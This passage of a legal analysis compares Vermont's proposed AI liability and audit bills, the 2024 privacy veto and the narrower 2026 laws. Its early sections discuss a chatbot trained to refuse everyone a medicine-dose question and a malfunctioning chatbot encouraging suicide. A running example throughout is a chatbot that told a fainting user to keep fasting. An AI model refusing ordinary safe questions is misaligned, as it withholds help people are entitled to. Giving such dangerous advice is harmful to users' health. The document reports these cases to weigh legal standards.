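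Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard because developers earn only part of the value AI brings to society. If a developer must still pay for every harm, it has reason to withhold useful things. Suppose people ask a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe. Most want to avoid an accident, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those few cases however sensible the answer was, so it may train the chatbot to refuse everybody. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

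Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to refuse the question about medicine, and that nobody is likely to design one precise enough to change it. This argument seems right for everyday uses but is less persuasive for the catastrophes that concern the Institute, where a refusal does little harm and a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Ramakrishnan notes that even there, a model that can attack computer networks may also help people defend them.

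Carelessness is still hard to prove under a negligence standard. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it from a model's behaviour alone when the model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. The chatbot that told a fainting woman to keep fasting might qualify. H.711 has no such rule, and its presumption helps the defendant instead. Ramakrishnan also warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. H.711's compulsory tests and filings partly counter this, which is probably a better reason to require them than the Division's limited power to review them.

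Some developers want a weaker rule than H.711's negligence standard, under which ordinary carelessness is enough for liability. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield a developer from liability for large-scale harm if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

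### A state rule for a national product

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects to states setting these rules at all and wants Congress to act instead. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that companies build AI for a national market, and that dozens of state laws with vague and differing standards would force them to hire lawyers instead of improving safety. Large laboratories could afford this better than small ones. He also doubts that judges and attorneys general have the expertise to apply the laws, and fears "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making anything safer.

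Arnold had already answered this objection in 2023, arguing that Congress should preserve state liability law even if it passes its own rules, because state liability law compensates victims and can adjust as new harms appear. Companies that sell cars or ladders nationwide already face fifty versions of negligence law, and H.711's duty of reasonable care would have added little to that burden. Frazier's objection is stronger against the filings, because a deployer working in many states might have to write a different assessment for each.

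A national rule would not necessarily reduce liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes a federal bill that would let individuals and federal and state attorneys general sue over harm from AI systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the White House favours a single standard that would override state laws, and recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. That limit would narrow H.711's duty to guard against crimes, but it wouldn't affect the fitness studio's member, because nobody misused the chatbot.

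## What became of the bills and their successors

The House sent H.710 and H.711 to its Committee on Commerce and Economic Development on 9 January 2024, and neither bill moved again. The Vermont Legislature's page for H.710 lists no meetings, witnesses or committee documents, and its page for H.711 lists no meetings. Neither page includes a reason for the lack of progress. In *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill*, Priestley (2024) described the lobbying she faced that spring but did not mention either AI bill.

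In 2026, Governor Phil Scott vetoed a different bill numbered H.710. It was about electricity generation, as Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes renewable energy bill H.710 and mental health literacy bill H.817* (2026) shows.

### H.121 and the right to sue

Priestley's essay was about H.121, a data privacy bill she championed in the same session. It would have limited the personal data that companies could collect, banned the sale of sensitive data, and set design rules for online services that children use. The House passed it 139 to 3, according to The Record's *Vermont governor rejects state's tough data privacy bill*. The legislature finished work on it in early May, according to Byte Back's *Proposed State Privacy Law Update* (2024).

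H.121 would also have given Vermonters a limited right to sue. Attorney General Clark (2024) explained in *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* that people could have sued only over sensitive data, such as a Social Security number or a face scan, and only for losses they had actually suffered. The company also had to hold data on at least 100,000 consumers, and would generally have had 45 to 90 days to fix the violation before being sued. The right would have expired in 2027 according to Clark, or in January 2029 according to The Record.

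Priestley wrote that lobbyists warned that the bill would "break the internet" and that technology companies would stop doing business in Vermont. Most of the pressure came through trade groups. One presented itself as a voice for small businesses, and she learned only later that large technology companies were paying for it.

Scott vetoed H.121 on 13 June 2024. In his letter to the House clerk, Scott (2024) called the right to sue a risk that would make Vermont "a national outlier". He accepted that it was narrow, but thought it would hurt mid-sized employers and said it was already frightening small ones. He also wanted to wait for court rulings on a similar children's code in California, and he objected to the bill's complexity and unusual definitions. He suggested that Vermont adopt Connecticut's privacy law instead. That law was the work of James Maroney, the senator whose AI draft H.710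 had drawn on. Priestley recalled in Red Clover Advisors' *Policymaking Meets Privacy AI Innovation* that it had taken him three years to pass.

Clark replied that the bill already exempted small businesses, and that Vermont consumers had been able to sue under the Consumer Protection Act since 1967. Without private suits, she argued, taxpayers would bear the whole cost of enforcement. Advertising groups sided with Scott, saying the suits would mainly benefit "opportunistic trial lawyers".

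Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On 17 June the House voted 128 to 17 in favour, but the Senate voted 14 to 15, six votes short, according to MediaPost's *Vermont Senate Fails To Override Governor's Veto Of Privacy Bill*.

The veto suggests that Scott would also have opposed H.711 if it had reached him. He rejected a right to sue that applied only to large data holders and covered only actual losses, while H.711 would have let harmed consumers sue companies of any size, with punitive damages for intentional violations. The veto doesn't explain why the committee left H.711 alone, because it came five months after the bill went there. H.710 didn't allow private suits, but Scott's complaint about unusual definitions could easily have applied to it, since Colorado's governor had signed the first broad law of that kind only weeks before the veto.

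### H.340: audits and appeals

Priestley filed two replacements in February 2025. The successor to H.710, the Vermont Legislature's *H.340* (2025), covers any "automated decision system", meaning a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation. It excludes basic software such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, unless the software materially affects someone's rights or welfare. This exclusion would have addressed the trade group's concern that California's AB 331 was broad enough to cover spreadsheets.

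H.340 drops the "controlling factor" test. An employer that uses the system in a consequential decision is a deployer, even if its manager reads all 200 résumés and gives the ranking little weight. The list of consequential decisions is also longer, and includes utilities, public benefits, adoption, policing, plagiarism checks and the allocation of tasks at work.

The biggest change is to the standard of care. H.710 required only reasonable care, while H.340 makes it unlawful to sell or use a system that produces algorithmic discrimination, however careful the company was. H.340's definition of discrimination also omits H.710's requirement that the difference be unjustified. For example, a program that scored warehouse applicants on how much they could lift would probably rank more men near the top. Under H.710, the employer could have argued that the job required lifting. H.340 has no such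 exception, though a court might well have inferred one.

The applicant in 150th place would have gained much more than the notice H.710 offered her. The employer would have to tell her about the program beforehand and, if it rejected her, explain the main reasons, including what she might have done to get a different result. She could then appeal to a trained person who had no part in the first decision. The employer would have 45 days to answer, or 90 if the case was complicated.

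H.340 also requires independent audits before deployment, six months later, and at least every 18 months after that. The vendor and the employer share responsibility and settle by contract who pays. An auditor can't take the job if it has done any work for the commissioning company in the past 12 months, so the same firm couldn't do the first two audits unless the vendor commissioned one and the employer the other. This would protect auditors' independence, but H.340 has no exemption for small businesses, and a small employer hiring for ten warehouse jobs might reasonably decide to read the résumés itself to avoid the audits.

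Companies would file the audits and yearly reports with the Attorney General, who would publish them in a database, with sensitive material removed from the reports. H.710's rules on watermarks and generative AI were dropped.

Unlike H.710, H.340 lets harmed consumers use all the remedies of the Consumer Protection Act. The Attorney General can also sue. The bill defines a consumer as any Vermont resident, which mostly solves the problem that a job applicant has bought nothing, but exemplary damages under the Consumer Protection Act would still depend on the price paid.

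### H.341: agents, small businesses and a ten-minute hearing

The second replacement, the Vermont Legislature's *H.341* (2025), keeps most of H.711, including its three kinds of inherently dangerous system, its nine harms, the filings with the state's Division of Artificial Intelligence and the right to sue. It adds AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own for a user or another AI system, and counts them as generative AI. A program that books flights on its own would therefore count as inherently dangerous under the bill.

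Deployers would also have to state whether "do not train" data had been removed from the training material. This is data whose owner or publisher has said it should not be used to train AI. H.341 would not forbid training on such data, although its duty of care would extend to violations of intellectual property rights.

The Attorney General could issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over information before any lawsuit begins. Companies could withhold trade secrets if they said they were doing so. The answers would be exempt from public records requests, so the fitness studio's member couldn't have used one to get the developer's test results.

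Unlike H.711, H.341 exempts every business that the US Small Business Administration defines as small, including the two-person furniture shop and very likely the fitness studio. The exemption also covers developers, so a start-up could release a model that was very good at attacking computer networks and have no obligations under the bill, which is strange for a measure about dangerous AI. The bill would preserve existing legal claims, so the studio's member could still bring an ordinary negligence case.

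H.341 also adopts the "controlling factor" test that H.340 drops. Under H.341, a system used in a consequential decision is high-risk only if it is a controlling factor in that decision, whereas H.711 covered any use. H.340 therefore covers the employer whose manager reads all 200 résumés, and H.341 probably doesn't. Under the 2024 bills, H.711 covered that employer and H.710 probably didn't. Neither of the newer bills explains the change.

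By the end of 2025, the legislature had listed one hearing each for H.340 and H.341, both on 1 April 2025. The agenda, the Vermont Legislature's *House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development* (2025), gave Priestley five minutes from 1:55 pm to present H.340, which is 23 pages long, and ten minutes from 2:00 pm for H.341. They were two of six bills on her list that afternoon. Her colleagues may have known more about the bills than this schedule suggests. Priestley told Red Clover Advisors that she takes committee members through her bills line by line in study sessions kept below a quorum.

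### H.792: AI as a product

In January 2026 Priestley introduced *H.792*, which drops the state filings and relies instead on product liability, the law that lets someone hurt by a faulty product sue its maker. It had 18 sponsors, twice as many as either of the 2025 bills.

The products in question are generative AI and "high-impact" systems. The high-impact list resembles H.341's high-risk list, but it omits elections and biometric data and adds systems that engage in a "synthetic relationship", such as companion chatbots. The phrase "inherently dangerous" remains only in the statement of intent.

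A developer would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care over the product's design, its warnings and instructions, or an express warranty. For a design claim, the fitness studio's member would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative design would have reduced it without making the chatbot much less useful. A version that stops giving fasting advice once a user mentions fainting would be a good candidate for that alternative. Under H.792, the comparison includes training, testing and how a product is released, so she could also argue for a more cautious launch.

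Read literally, the text also requires an injured person to prove that the developer "accounted for" both the intended uses of its systems and the foreseeable unintended ones. This looks like a drafting mistake, because she would want to prove the opposite.

A claim about warnings also depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and it fails if the danger was open and obvious. Many jurors might think it obvious that a person who has fainted twice should eat. If the member were 16, the court would presume that the danger wasn't obvious to her.

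An express warranty is a specific factual promise. If the developer falsely advertised that a doctor checked all the chatbot's diet advice, the member could sue, provided she relied on that claim and a doctor's check would have prevented the harm. An advertisement that called the chatbot a brilliant coach wouldn't give her grounds to sue, since the bill excludes general praise.

Developers could earn a rebuttable presumption that a product was not defective by testing and auditing it, reducing foreseeable risks as far as possible, disclosing those risks, and keeping a data sheet on the system for the Attorney General. Products likely to attract children would carry extra duties, including an assessment of how the product affects children's development. A deployer would earn the same presumption by having a suitable risk management policy. H.792 bases much of this on "industry best practices",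 where H.341 used the NIST framework. This gives AI companies a fair amount of influence over the standard courts would apply to them.

These conditions resemble those in the Center for Humane Technology's liability framework. H.792 excludes small businesses from its definition of a deployer, but the exclusion is loosely worded. A business is small if it has fewer than 20 employees *or* fewer than 10,000 users of its product, so a company with 5,000 employees and 9,000 users would qualify as small.

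Larger deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially changed the product or deliberately misused it against the developer's warranty. This puts most of the burden on developers, as Priestley intended. She told Jenkins (2025), in *Q&A*, that when she focuses on developers, it is often because she wants "innovation by the little guys".

The court would also reduce the member's damages by her share of the fault. If a jury put her loss at $100,000 and found her 20% at fault for continuing the fast, she would get $80,000.

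### H.784: chatbots and strict liability

The House had sent another of Priestley's bills to the same committee a day before it sent H.792. That earlier bill, the Vermont Legislature's *H.784* (2026), makes a chatbot provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took "all reasonable care". The studio's member would still have to prove that the advice caused her collapse, but not that the provider was careless or that a safer design existed.

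The rule is easy to miss because it comes on page 14 of 15, and the statement of purpose at the front mentions only privacy, disclosure and users' access to their own data. Most of the bill concerns those subjects. Providers could not use chat logs to target advertising or train on an adult's chats without clear consent, and they would have to remind users every hour that they were talking to a machine. A user could sue for at least $5,000 for each violation of the privacy rules. A company that trained on the chats of 1,000 adults without their consent could owe $5 million if they all sued.

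H.784 defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, and it has no small-business exemption. The fitness studio would probably not be liable under H.792, but it would be liable under H.784 even if it had done nothing wrong. Both bills preserve other legal claims, so if both had passed, a person hurt by a chatbot would presumably have sued under H.784. H.792's limits on developers' liability would then have mattered mainly for other kinds of AI. A committee would have had to choose between the two rules, but the Vermont Legislature's records show no action on either bill between referral and April 2026.

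H.340, H.341, H.784 and H.792 all died when the 2026 session ended, because that session was the last of the two-year term. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) marks H.341 "Dead" and lists its February 2025 referral as the last action.

### The laws Vermont passed in 2026

After President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, the House commerce committee met on 23 January 2026 to discuss his executive order. Its chair, Michael Marcotte, asked whether Vermont needed a definition of AI at all, according to a transcript published by Golden Dome VT (2026). In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

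Vermont's main technology law of 2026 was S.71, a privacy law that Scott signed on 16 June, two years after he vetoed H.121. It closely resembles Connecticut's privacy law, as he had asked, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, and until the end of June 2029 the Attorney General may give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature added a statement that it will consider a private right of action if the Attorney General doesn't get enough money to enforce the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

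The Forum counts S.71 among the broadest privacy laws in the country. EPIC is much less enthusiastic in *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). It and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against the bill in the hope of something stronger. In late 2025, Priestley had said she would "place money on" several states passing strong privacy laws the next year. Whether Vermont's law counts as strong depends largely on how much weight one gives to private lawsuits.

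Part of H.710's purpose survived in S.71, which requires companies to write an impact assessment when they use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data, to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. People can opt out of such profiling. If it has already affected them, they can, where feasible, question the result, learn the reason for it and see the data used. In housing cases, they can also correct the data and have the company decide again.

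S.71's exemptions remove much of this, and the applicant in 150th place gets nothing from the act. H.710 covered credit, criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing and insurance. S.71 exempts banks, insurers, many health care providers and some government bodies, and *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a round-up by the Vermont law firm DRM, also lists educational records and employment data as exempt. Housing is the main area left, and even there a landlord who relies on a credit report that complies with federal law may fall outside the act.

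Scott accepted private suits in another bill, H.639, which he signed the same week. It lets consumers sue genetic testing companies after giving them 30 days to fix the problem. That right covers a single small industry, whereas H.711 would have covered most commercial AI.

The AI laws that passed were also narrow. H.816 bars AI from providing mental health treatment or counselling without a qualified professional. Therapists may still use AI tools if they review the results and take responsibility for them. H.816 would prevent a company from offering the studio's members a chatbot as their therapist, but it wouldn't cover the diet advice. H.814 extends the state's AI advisory council to 2030, orders more studies, and recognises "neurological rights", such as protection from unauthorised technological changes to a person's mental functions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't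 give businesses specific duties tied to those rights. Scott vetoed H.727, a bill that James (2026) defended in *Scott's data center veto was a mistake* as protecting electricity customers from the costs of large AI data centres.

Legislators also removed broader AI and chatbot provisions from H.211, a bill on data brokers, before passing it. They dropped a proposed two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools, leaving a register of educational software. DRM expects new bills on educational technology and AI in schools in the session beginning in January 2027.
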